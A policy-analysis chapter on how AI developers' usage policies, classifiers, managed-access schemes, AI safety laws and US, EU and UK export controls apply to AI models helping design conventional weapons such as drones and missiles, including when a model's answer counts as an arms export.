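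Anthropic and OpenAI both ban weapon design even when the weapon is legal, so a licensed gunmaker may not use Claude or ChatGPT to design a hunting rifle. Anthropic is more lenient about buying and selling, where it forbids only illegal deals and attempts to get round licensing or export controls. OpenAI forbids all weapons procurement, which, read literally, would stop a hunter from asking where to buy the rifle. OpenAI presumably doesn't enforce the rule that way, so its wording is a poor guide to what ChatGPT will answer.

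Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and vaguer. It bans content that facilitates violent extremism or illegal activities. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app list "guides for building weapons" among the things the app should not produce. But the guidelines state a goal for the product rather than a condition the customer accepts, and the quoted phrase describes instructions better than it describes flight code.

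Meta's policy for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, bans military uses, weapon development and anything subject to the ITAR, the US rules on exporting military items and the information needed to make them. The policy that xAI published for its Grok models in January 2025 names weapons of mass destruction but not conventional weapons. The Chinese developer DeepSeek barred all military use in the licence for its V3 model, but less than a month later it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people do with the software.

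| Developer | Text and date | Conventional weapons | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage policy, November 2026 | Banned | Tailored contracts for some |
| OpenAI | Usage policies, November 2026 | Banned by name | Case-by-case approval |
| Google | Use policy, December 2024; undated app guidelines | App should not give guides for building weapons | Dropped its own pledge against weapons work in February 2025 |
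| Meta | Llama 4 policy, April 2025 | Banned | US agencies and contractors exempt since November 2024, some allies later |
| xAI | Acceptable use policy, January 2025 | Not named | Has sold a government version of Grok since July 2025 |
| DeepSeek | V3 licence, December 2024; R1 licence, January 2025 | All military use banned for V3, no limit for R1 | No exception for V3, none needed for R1 |

Anthropic's November policy also has rules for customers who let Claude control hardware without a person approving each action. If the hardware could hurt someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it, and a controller that doesn't depend on the model must enforce limits such as maximum speed and force. These rules don't apply to code, waypoints or toolpaths (the movements a machine tool follows) that a qualified person reviews first. For example, a workshop can have Claude write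 the toolpath for a bracket as long as a machinist checks it. The policy doesn't require a person to approve an order for motors, so a customer can let Claude buy parts by itself if they aren't for a weapon.

### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic can write a contract that fits a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards to be adequate. Its policy mentions only governmental customers, so a private missile maker apparently can't get such a contract for its own projects. OpenAI can exempt any partner, including a company, after considering who the partner is, what it wants to do and how it will prevent misuse. The exemption covers only that partner, that use and those conditions. Any national security use also needs OpenAI's approval, even if it involves no weapon.

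A contract that permits weapons work may not be enough to give a customer access, because a model trained to refuse such work may still refuse it. Anthropic has also provided custom models to national security customers, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it was the first company to do so. He published the statement during the dispute over which limits the Pentagon would accept.

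OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships rule out mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgment, and attempts to evade legal oversight, but they don't address weapons design. OpenAI also declines to distinguish between offensive and defensive operations, arguing that people can describe the same operation as either. Its decision on a missile project would therefore depend largely on the customer. OpenAI expects to work with the United States and its allies, but an alliance isn't sufficient, and it also considers human rights and democratic oversight.

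OpenAI compares its approval process to common law, in which each decision becomes a precedent for later ones. But it promises to share those precedents only within the company, so voters and legislators can't look up which weapons projects it has approved. This weakens its claim that democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI.

### From a request to an answer

The first automatic check is usually a classifier that scores how likely a request is to be about weapons, often using the earlier conversation or the model's draft answer as well. If the score is above a threshold chosen by the company, the company can block the exchange or send it to a weaker model. A lower threshold catches more weapons requests but also stops more civilian ones. The model may also refuse on its own.

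Sending a request to a weaker model is less restrictive than blocking it, since a civilian engineer still gets some help. Doing so limited what the bird flu researcher got from Claude, but for guidance software it would restrict only the harder abilities. In the drone tests, Sonnet 5 seldom hit even a parked car, yet it was nearly as good as the leading models at dropping payloads on a stationary target.

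Staff can also review an account's activity over weeks or months, and a single blocked request may prompt such a review. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented the scientists as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days.

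Anthropic can respond to a violation by warning users, slowing or suspending their access, or banning them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but that total covers violations of every kind and doesn't show how many involved weapons. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to enforce its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

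Access depends partly on location, because Anthropic offers Claude only in certain countries. The Chinese user working on the anti-torpedo weapon and the Moscow procurement manager both broke this rule as well as the usage policy. A location rule makes enforcement easier, since the company can close an account in an unsupported country without proving what the user was building. But it doesn't stop weapons developers in supported countries, and it also shuts out farmers and students who live elsewhere.

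Identity checks are newer and patchier. Since July 2026, Anthropic has been able to ask consumer users to confirm their age or identity in some circumstances, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*. The change doesn't apply to Anthropic's business and developer services. Identity checks also don't reveal what a user is designing.

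OpenAI and Anthropic both try to control resale, because a developer may not know who is using its models through a reseller. OpenAI requires businesses to get its approval before giving outsiders direct access to its models, and Anthropic bans unauthorised resale.

### Weapons classifiers and the problem of rare misuse

In September 2026, Anthropic announced classifiers it had launched after investigating the weapons cases. They are meant to detect and block requests about high-yield explosives and weapons development. Anthropic concedes that they "will be imperfect" because the engineering involved is dual-use. The announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the classifiers make mistakes.

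The rarity of weapons requests, which makes broad refusals costly for civilians, also makes it hard for staff to check what a classifier flags. Suppose, as an invented example, that customers send 10 million engineering requests, of which 100 are for weapons. The classifier catches 95% of the weapons requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. The share of flags that are correct is

share correct = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

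where p is the share of requests that are for weapons, s is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of innocent requests that it wrongly flags. Here p is 0.00001, s is 0.95 and f is 0.001. The classifier catches 95 weapons requests and flags about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

Catching every weapons request would barely help, because only 100 of about 10,100 flags would then be correct. Reducing false alarms would help much more. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 innocent requests.

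Checking every flag by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one full-time reviewer about 42 weeks. The reviewer would find 95 weapons requests, or one for every 106 flags. After a hundred false alarms in a row, a reviewer may well approve the next request without looking closely. Human review would also take far too long for an engineer waiting for an answer, so the software has to decide whether to block a request, and people can only review it afterwards.

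Automatic refusals are more tolerable than they look from these numbers, as long as the company only refuses the request. Suppose 100,000 accounts each send 100 of the 10 million requests. About 9.5% of innocent users would have at least one request wrongly blocked. They would be annoyed, but most could rephrase the request or do the work themselves. If the company instead closed every account after its first flag, it would lose about 9,500 innocent customers. Anthropic is therefore right to tell users that a block is not in itself evidence of a violation.

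Counting flags by account makes it much more likely that staff are reviewing a real case. Suppose the 100 weapons requests come from five accounts, 20 from each, and staff review only accounts with three or more flags. All five weapons accounts would almost certainly meet that threshold, along with about 15 innocent ones. Staff would then review about 20 accounts instead of 10,000 requests, and about one in four of those accounts would be a real case.

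That result is too optimistic because it assumes that false alarms occur at random. The classifier would probably flag the same people by mistake repeatedly. A student who spends a term simulating a sounding rocket, which carries scientific instruments, might set it off every week. A reviewer who reads the whole project can often clear the student, but needs to know some engineering as well as the company's rules.

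### Managed access for engineers

With managed access, a company doesn't have to guess a customer's purpose from a few lines of code. Anthropic's policy lists two such schemes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, but no equivalent for engineering. People can apply for adjusted safeguards if the automatic blocks interfere with their legitimate work, and each programme has its own conditions. OpenAI started a similar scheme in February 2026, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which security specialists verify their identity.

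In cybersecurity, a convenient test is whether a computer system's owner has agreed to the attack. Anthropic allows security research on a user's own systems, on systems whose owner has given permission, and within programs that pay outsiders to report flaws. An applicant can prove permission with a contract or a public notice.

In biology there is no such owner to ask, so a company has to rely more on the applicant's institution, laboratory and research plan. Even these don't settle whether anyone should carry out the project, although the employer's name does show who is responsible for it. The bird flu researcher had what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, but the experiments might still have produced a more dangerous virus.

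Engineering is closer to biology in this respect, since nobody can give permission on behalf of a weapon's target. An engineering programme would first have to decide which abilities need a check. Holding a survey drone on course in the wind does not, because free autopilots already do it. Homing in on a moving vehicle, dropping a load accurately and flying without satellite signals are better candidates for a check, but civilians want these abilities too. Rescue teams follow people from the air, delivery firms drop parcels, and airliners cross regions where armies jam satellite navigation.

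For those abilities, the AI company would need to know who the applicant works for, what the finished vehicle will carry and who will receive it. A delivery firm could provide proof of permission from the aviation authority, along with details of the drone it flies and a few of its customers. An arms maker could provide a government contract, which the AI company could ask the ministry to confirm. Export rules may also require the AI company to check the nationality of everyone on the team.

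The checks would have to continue after approval. If a firm opened an account to work on parcel delivery drones, a reviewer has to be able to notice if someone uses it to write code that makes a drone dive into vehicles. OpenAI's practice of approving one partner for one use under set conditions is a good model. But some business customers want zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store their conversations. That protects trade secrets but leaves a reviewer with much less to read, so an AI company could reasonably require approved users to accept some logging.

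Managed access would probably work best for big manufacturers, which have contracts, lawyers and a government to vouch for them. A student rocket club would struggle to prove much about itself. A university could vouch for the club and take responsibility for it, but some honest people would still have nobody to vouch for them.

### Do safety frameworks and AI laws cover conventional weapons?

Besides usage policies for customers, developers publish safety frameworks that set rules for themselves about which dangers to test for and when to add protections or hold a model back. The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary framework cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful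 manipulation. Conventional weapons are on neither list, and they are not among the dangers tracked in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

Anthropic chose to test whether models could guide a drone into a car, and it published the scores. But none of the thresholds it has promised to act on would make it delay a model, even one that hit the car every time.

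The new AI laws mostly have the same gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for handling "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight.

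For conventional weapons, California's SB 53 regulates an AI system that operates the weapon but not one that designs it. Suppose someone uses a model to design a drone swarm, launches it and kills 60 people. SB 53 would not count this as a catastrophic risk, even though enough people died, because the swarm is not a CBRN weapon and a person rather than the model committed the murders. The law would cover the case if the model had flown the drones and picked the victims without supervision.

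New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from a model committing a crime without meaningful human intervention. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

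The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's compliance framework lists nearly the same risks. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public security. A company could decide that missile guidance is one of these, though the code doesn't require it to. Signing is voluntary and Meta has refused, but it must still comply with the EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies follow.

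Lawmakers could close the gap by dropping the list of weapons and keeping the threshold for deaths. A drone swarm that could kill 60 people would then count, whatever it carried. But software for lorries, chemical plants and airliners can also contribute to 60 deaths, so developers might have to assess almost everything their models can do. A narrower amendment could add to the list expert-level help with weapons that can kill more than 50 people in one attack. That would cover ballistic missiles and large drone swarms, but not rifles or a single drone carrying a grenade.

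## When does an AI's answer count as an arms export?

The new AI safety laws mostly ignore the design of conventional weapons, but US export law has covered it for decades. A company needs a licence to send a foreign customer the plans for a missile's guidance system, just as it does to send the guidance system itself. If an AI model writes equivalent plans for a user abroad, the same law probably applies, even though its drafters had human engineers in mind.

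The State Department administers the ITAR, which covers military items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones. Both sets of rules control information as well as objects.

### Information, whoever wrote it

The ITAR calls the information it controls technical data. *Technical data*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines this as information required to design, make, assemble, operate, repair or modify a military item. Blueprints, plans and instructions qualify, and so does software directly related to a military item. General principles that schools and universities commonly teach do not, and neither do basic descriptions of what an item is for. A model can therefore explain to anyone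 how feedback steers a vehicle, but the control settings for a particular missile are probably technical data.

The EAR covers "technology", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. It can be a formula, a computer-aided design file or a conversation. Changing the design of an existing item creates a new item, and information about the new design counts as technology for developing or producing it. This matters for AI because users often ask a model to adapt something free. The Yemeni rocket cell started with a free autopilot, but that didn't automatically exempt the code Claude wrote to adapt it from export controls.

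Neither definition specifies who or what must produce the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, which presents work by the Law Reform Institute, a legal research group, concludes that existing law clearly covers AI answers. A missile schematic is as useful to an enemy in a chat window as in a leaked document. The article's reading is hard to fault, because if AI answers were exempt, anyone could evade the law by having an AI redraw a blueprint.

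### The "required" test

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items to control. It includes the US, the UK, Russia and most EU countries, but not China. Each member applies the lists through its own law. The lists generally control information only if it is "required" for a listed item, a term the BIS glossary explains with an example.

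Suppose a product is on the list only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Manufacturing techniques A, B and C together can produce a 399 MHz version, and adding D and E raises the speed to 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are "required", because they are "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance. A model could therefore teach a beginner A, B and C, which may be most of the manufacturing work, without releasing controlled information, but it could release some in a few lines by telling an experienced engineer about E.

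The test covers more information when an entry has no performance figure. If the list covers an aircraft because it is specially designed for military use, any information peculiar to making it military is "required", however minor. The ITAR also uses "required" in its definition of technical data but doesn't define the term, so a company can't be sure that the Commerce Department's narrow meaning applies there.

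The "required" test depends on engineering rather than on the user's intentions. A related BIS rule on equipment for setting off explosives gives the example of a garage door opener, which could trigger a bomb but isn't specially designed to do so, because its range is limited and its signal coding is simple. AI companies' usage policies, by contrast, ban weapons work whatever its technical level. A filter that enforces such a policy will let some controlled answers through to civilian engineers and block some uncontrolled ones that a bomb-maker asks for.

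### When information is already public

Both sets of rules exempt public information, but they define it differently. Under the EAR, information is published once the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* says that posting it on a public website is enough, except for some gun files that are ready to load into a machine.

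The ITAR's exemption for the "public domain" is narrower than the EAR's. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* lists the qualifying routes, including bookstores, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. Other kinds of public release count only if the responsible government agency approved them. The State Department once held that pictures on the internet were not in the public domain because the definition didn't mention the internet, a position that Export Law Blog ridiculed. A model's word-for-word copy of a web page may therefore be exempt from the EAR but still restricted under the ITAR.

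Just Security argues that a model can combine scattered public facts into new information that no source contained. *Anatomy of AI projects from the vantage point of export controls*, from the Canadian law firm Lavery, says that a model trained on controlled information may repeat or combine it for users. Removing that information from the training data would help prevent the model from repeating it, but wouldn't stop the model from working it out from public sources.

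Just Security also argues that an answer to one user isn't published, because only that user receives it. The EAR treat information as published if it is available through subscriptions open to everybody, so an AI company could reply that its answers qualify because anyone can subscribe. But a magazine's subscribers all get the same issue, whereas a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it. The reply is even weaker for a company that turns away customers in some countries, since its subscriptions aren't open to everybody. Managed access weakens it further, because the more carefully a company chooses who may get an answer, the harder it is to call the answer published.

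### What the Law Reform Institute found

The institute tested whether models already give out controlled information. It worked with an ITAR expert who used to assess for the State Department whether particular items fell under the regulations. They questioned publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of the Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The questions were direct and used no tricks to get round safeguards, so a determined user would probably have got more.

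The institute describes this as a proof of concept and keeps the categories secret to avoid giving anyone a guide. Just Security doesn't report how many questions the testers asked or how many answers were harmless, so "at least one category" could mean that a model gave out controlled information often or only once. The State Department doesn't appear to have ruled on any of the answers, so their status depends on the judgement of the institute and its expert.

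The tests show that the legal question is no longer hypothetical, but nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. That matters legally because information that doesn't work is arguably not "required" to make anything. A wrong answer might therefore not be technical data, although it would be risky for a company to rely on that defence.

### Is the developer the exporter?

Export law holds the exporter responsible for getting a licence. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" sending an item abroad. If Boeing ships a part to a foreign buyer, Boeing is the exporter. If a user in China asks an American model for missile data, the user is the recipient. The Law Reform Institute therefore argues that, for closed models, the exporter has to be the company that runs the model, since it decides who gets access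 and which safeguards to use.

The consequences would be severe, because civil penalties under export law don't depend on intent or carelessness. The company could still be liable if a user tricked the model into answering.

In 2009 BIS advised that a company renting out computing power over the internet is not the exporter of what its customers produce with it. An AI company's lawyer could argue that a model is also a rented tool and that the user makes the design. This argument works if the user pastes in finished flight code and asks for clearer comments, but it is weak if the user asks for guidance code they couldn't have written, because the model then supplies the controlled part.

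CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, puts more weight on rules that apply when someone knows of a weapons purpose. It lists AI development without such knowledge among the activities that US export controls do not or could not cover. A developer unaware of any weapons purpose would therefore have more freedom than under the institute's argument, though CSET was writing about developing and using AI systems rather than about individual answers.

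The State and Commerce Departments could settle when an AI's answer counts as an export, but they had issued no authoritative guidance when Just Security published its article. In August 2026 the ITAR's definition of technical data still did not mention AI answers, and neither did the EAR's definitions of "export" and "published". In June 2026 the government used export powers to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. In Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer points out that the controls have always covered intangible technology and software. But the June order applied to whole models, so it didn't settle who exports a particular answer.

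According to Just Security, this leaves AI companies with three bad options: classify every answer, refuse to discuss whole fields, or take the legal risk. Classification normally takes an expert hours and depends on who is asking. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as an export if a South African receives it in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Users can also lie about their nationality and location. Refusing every question related to the lists would deny students and civilian firms help with much of aerospace and advanced manufacturing, while Chinese developers faced no comparable restrictions.

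A company can also refuse a narrower range of requests, as Anthropic tries to do with its weapons classifiers. But no filter can guarantee compliance with a rule that penalises innocent mistakes. The institute sensibly proposes strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for other dual-use items, taking into account what foreign models can already provide. Its article cites no case in which either agency has penalised a company for a model's answer, so the legal risk may so far be more theoretical than the institute suggests.

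### One drone program, three customers

Suppose a user asks a closed American model for source code that keeps a small drone on course after it loses its satellite signal. The drone would estimate its position from its motion sensors and camera. The user might be a civilian survey firm, a foreign student at a US university, or a foreign arms maker under US sanctions.

The company would first check the lists. According to eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, the ITAR covers guidance systems specially designed for missiles, flight controls that avoid hostile threats by themselves, and flight controls that let drones operate as a swarm. A system that only holds a course is none of these, and a cheap drone's sensors fall far short of the navigation equipment on the list. The EAR's list is more of a problem. One entry covers aircraft navigation units that, for up to four minutes after losing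 every outside reference, can still calculate their position to within ten metres at least half the time. A related entry covers software specially designed to bring a system up to that standard.

Most of the program would not be "required" for such a unit. The code that reads the sensors and tilts the drone into the wind would also work in a drone that drifts 100 metres off course. Only the part that brings the error below ten metres is peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. The best code in Anthropic's navigation test sometimes kept the error below ten metres without a signal. The test and the list use different measures, but the result gives companies reason not to assume that their models' code is always too inaccurate to be controlled.

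BIS exempts some software that was developed for general use, as long as documents from the time of development prove it. The user's conversation with the model might be such a document. It would support the company's claim to the exemption if the user mentioned only survey flights, and weaken it if the user mentioned warheads.

The EAR don't control code that the model copies from a free autopilot on a public website, because that code is already published. Any new code it writes is unpublished until somebody posts it. Posting it would lift the controls from then on, but it wouldn't excuse an earlier export without a licence.

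The remaining questions depend on the customer.

| Customer | New code that meets the listed standard | New code below that standard | Code already published |
|---|---|---|---|
| US survey firm with only American staff | No export | No export | No export |
| Foreign student in the US | Deemed export, and nationality determines whether it needs a licence | Deemed export, usually without a licence | Not controlled |
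| Sanctioned arms maker abroad | Needs a licence | Usually still needs a licence | Code not controlled, but helping to use it may be illegal |

The survey firm's case is the simplest because nothing leaves the country. It becomes harder if the firm hires a foreign engineer or takes the drone, with the code on board, to a job in Chile.

The problem for the student is the deemed export, a release of controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States that the law treats as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign, so a student with a green card can have the code. Under the EAR, the person's country is that of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, it is every country where they hold or have ever held citizenship, according to the May 2025 text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The law firm WSGR describes a State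 Department proposal to count only current ties. An AI company usually doesn't know a student's citizenship history or residency status.

A deemed export under the EAR can involve technology or source code but not object code, the compiled form that computers run. Chatbots normally write source code, so the exclusion for object code usually doesn't apply to their answers.

Neither of the two exemptions familiar to universities fits the student's request well. The EAR don't control what a university teaches in a catalogue course, but a chatbot's answer isn't part of such a course. They also don't control the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, but that exemption doesn't cover controlled information given to the student for the research. The student's thesis could therefore be free of controls while the model's answer needed a licence.

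In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of illegally exporting technical data from an Air Force drone project, partly by giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to it. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Criminal guilt requires wilfulness, and university staff had warned Roth about the rules. A company that unknowingly exports technical data by answering a student's question has a much stronger defence against criminal charges, though it could still face a civil penalty.

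### Catch-all controls and the arms maker

Sending the code to the arms maker is an ordinary export, so listed code needs a licence that the government would almost certainly refuse. Unlisted code may still need a licence under catch-all controls, which depend on who will use an item or for what. eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, the catch-all for rockets and drones, requires a licence for any item under the EAR if the exporter knows that it will help to develop, make or operate a drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres in certain countries, including China and Iran. If the drone is meant to deliver chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the range doesn't matter and the rule applies almost everywhere.

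Small attack drones rarely fly 300 kilometres, so this catch-all rule doesn't cover many of them. But an exporter also needs a licence if they know the code is for a drone in one of those countries and can't find out its range or purpose. Other rules restrict exports to military customers in particular countries and to companies on a blacklist called the Entity List. Treasury Department sanctions can also forbid any business with the arms maker. Publications are generally exempt from those sanctions, but the Treasury doesn't extend the exemption to material made to order, which is what a chatbot produces.

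Much of the catch-all system depends on what the exporter knows. CSET explains that knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and that deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence. An exporter who notices warning signs has to resolve them before going ahead. A salesperson who hears a customer describe a missile clearly knows about it, but if the customer tells only a chatbot and no employee reads the conversation, it is uncertain whether the company knows. If a classifier flagged the conversation and staff ignored the flag, the company would struggle to claim ignorance.

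CSET points out that the EAR forbid US persons, including companies, from helping to develop missiles and CBRN weapons abroad without permission, even if the information involved is public. The ITAR also treat helping a foreign person to develop an item on the Munitions List as a "defense service" that needs approval. Explaining a free autopilot to a missile engineer could therefore be illegal even though downloading it is not. These rules on assistance fit chatbots better than the rules on documents do, because much of what a chatbot offers is tailored help.

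### Nuclear designs and the *Progressive* case

A stricter law covers nuclear weapons information, and it applies even if nothing crosses a border. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. Such information is called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government file. Read literally, the law would make an accurate warhead design secret as soon as a model wrote it, even for an American user in the United States.

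The only major court fight over this came in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the idea together from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to the bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster.

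While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher that contained similar information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

Morland slowly combined scattered facts into an explanation that none of his sources gave, a task a language model can do in minutes. The temporary ban is a precedent for treating such a combination as secret even when its parts are public, but a weak one because the appeal never finished. The way the case ended also shows that a ban achieves little once one copy is public.

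Born-secret information is unusually hard for an AI company to check, because the company's staff can't tell whether a warhead design is accurate without knowledge they aren't allowed to have. Anthropic has therefore relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration to test its models.

### Free-speech limits

*The Progressive* defended itself with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. US courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or rules that stop speech before it happens. A licence requirement can be a prior restraint because the speaker has to wait for permission. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, argue that the Constitution significantly limits how the government can regulate AI, and accept that the First Amendment may give a model's outputs some protection.

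In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also said that the government can regulate what code does if it has an important enough interest in doing so. Guidance code explains an idea to an engineer, but it also steers a drone once someone loads it, so it is open to regulation for what it does.

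The 2010 Supreme Court case *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* is closer to the arms maker's request. The court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist organisations expert advice in coordination with them, even advice about peaceful methods. People could still speak independently about the same subjects. That distinction suits AI answers fairly well, since a debugging session for one customer is more like coordinated advice than a navigation textbook available to anyone.

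CSET argues that the controls on US persons raise no problem of prior restraint because they restrict activities rather than information. That distinction seems weak for advice, which consists of words and which the Supreme Court treated as speech in the 2010 case, even though it upheld the ban.

It is also unclear whose speech an AI's answer is. A company can hardly say it meant a sentence that nobody there has read, but American users have their own right to receive information. The First Amendment doesn't protect foreigners abroad. The government therefore has a stronger case for stopping a company from helping a foreign arms maker than for stopping an American student in the United States from getting the same explanation.

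### Safety tests that may need a licence

Export law can also hinder tests of what a model will reveal. Developers test their models' knowledge of biological weapons with outside specialists, many of whom are foreign. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, point out that if a test produces controlled information, showing it to a Canadian colleague in the same American office counts as an export to Canada. Khawam and Schnabel work at the Law Reform Institute, so their article extends the institute's argument rather than independently supporting it.

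A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. A company can delay its release, use only American testers or risk breaking the law. The EAR don't require a licence to share many biological technologies with people from countries in the Australia Group, whose mostly Western members coordinate controls on chemical and biological exports. The ITAR make no such exception for military biological agents, even for Britain, Canada or Australia. The agencies that administer the two sets of rules can both grant permissions that last several years, which would help a company that uses the same testers repeatedly.

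American testers may also worry, because the EAR forbid US persons to provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" the design of biological weapons, and they test whether a model will describe one. Bloomfield and colleagues think the rule shouldn't cover good-faith testing, but they want BIS to confirm this.

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general permission to test models for CBRN risks without individual licences. The permission would not cover tests involving missiles or conventional drones. If a company repeated Anthropic's strike test with a foreign engineer, it might need a licence once the model's code became good enough to fall under export controls. Testing would then become harder just as the model became more dangerous.

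The same problem affects a developer's own foreign staff, who may use a model before it has its final safeguards. The June 2026 order barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use. Under these plans, a developer logs prompts, screens the staff who use the model, limits their access and audits the results.

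Bloomfield and colleagues propose an exemption for approved organisations that test models with specialists from low-risk countries, screen their staff and keep records for the government. They also see a benefit in the current law, because a company that may be liable for its model's answers has a reason to find out what they contain. The best combination would exempt the tests and keep that liability for answers given to the public.

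### How EU and UK rules differ

European countries control much the same items as the United States, since most of them also use the Wassenaar lists, but they have no general deemed-export rule. Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, sharing technology is normally an export only if it goes to someone outside the EU. A foreign student in Berlin could therefore get the drone code from a European model without an export, although under US rules sharing it with the same student in Boston might require a licence. A separate EU rule on technical assistance can apply to foreign visitors if the help is for certain weapons.

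The EU defines the exporter of electronic technology as whoever decides to transmit it or make it available abroad. A developer decides to offer its model but doesn't decide what each answer contains, so European lawyers could have much the same argument as American ones. The outcome may also vary by country, because national authorities, rather than the EU, issue the licences.

The EU's catch-all control covers unlisted items for CBRN weapons, for missiles that can carry them, and for some military uses in countries under an arms embargo. The embargo rule has no minimum range, so it can cover a short-range attack drone that the American rocket and drone rule would not cover. An exporter who learns of any of these uses must tell the national authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

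Britain kept most of the EU system after leaving, and added a control on sharing technology within the country if the sender knows it is for weapons of mass destruction abroad. It also vets students and researchers from many countries before they start work in sensitive technical subjects. Vetting a student once is more practical than checking every chatbot conversation, but it misses chatbot users who aren't at a university. 3PB, a group of British barristers, notes that the UK's rules were written for physical goods and human inventors.

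Using an American model in Europe doesn't avoid American law. The EAR cover US-origin technology wherever it is, so a British engineer who forwards controlled code from Claude to a colleague in Turkey may need American permission as well as British. If the engineer combines the code with British technology, the EAR generally don't cover the result if the controlled American part is no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for exports to a few countries such as Iran. To apply this test, the engineer would have to estimate the value of a few dozen lines of code from Claude.

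## Can governments restrict the AI model itself?

Checking every answer a model gives to foreign users is slow and uncertain, so a government may prefer to restrict the model itself. It could require a licence to send the weights abroad, to share the training data, or to let foreigners use the model online. In June 2026 the United States cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models for about two and a half weeks. The government could try to use the same powers on a model that designs missiles, although weapon design wasn't the reason in that case.

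### Listing a model or its training data

Export control lists mostly cover physical items, along with some related software and technology. An AI model is normally controlled only if it is connected to a listed item. According to a 2026 SIPRI analysis by Kolja Brockmann, software can need a licence if it was "specially designed or modified" for developing, making or using a listed item. Technology can need one if it is "required" for the item's controlled performance.

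General-purpose models usually fail both tests because their developers build them for thousands of jobs. Claude Opus 5 can write code for attack drones, but people also use it to draft letters. The basic learning algorithms are even less likely to pass, since engineers can use the same ones to train a translation program or a missile tracker. A model could therefore be very good at designing a listed weapon without being controlled itself, though governments differ in how strictly they read the tests.

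Training data can be easier to classify. A mapmaker, a car company or an army might want a collection of road photographs, but it has far fewer civilian uses once people have labelled the vehicles as tanks, radar trucks and missile launchers. The "friendly" and "enemy" labels that the banned Russian drone team used have almost no civilian use, so the team's data and program could well count as specially designed for a weapon. SIPRI says that many arms makers label their own data or commission a private collection, which makes the purpose easier to establish.

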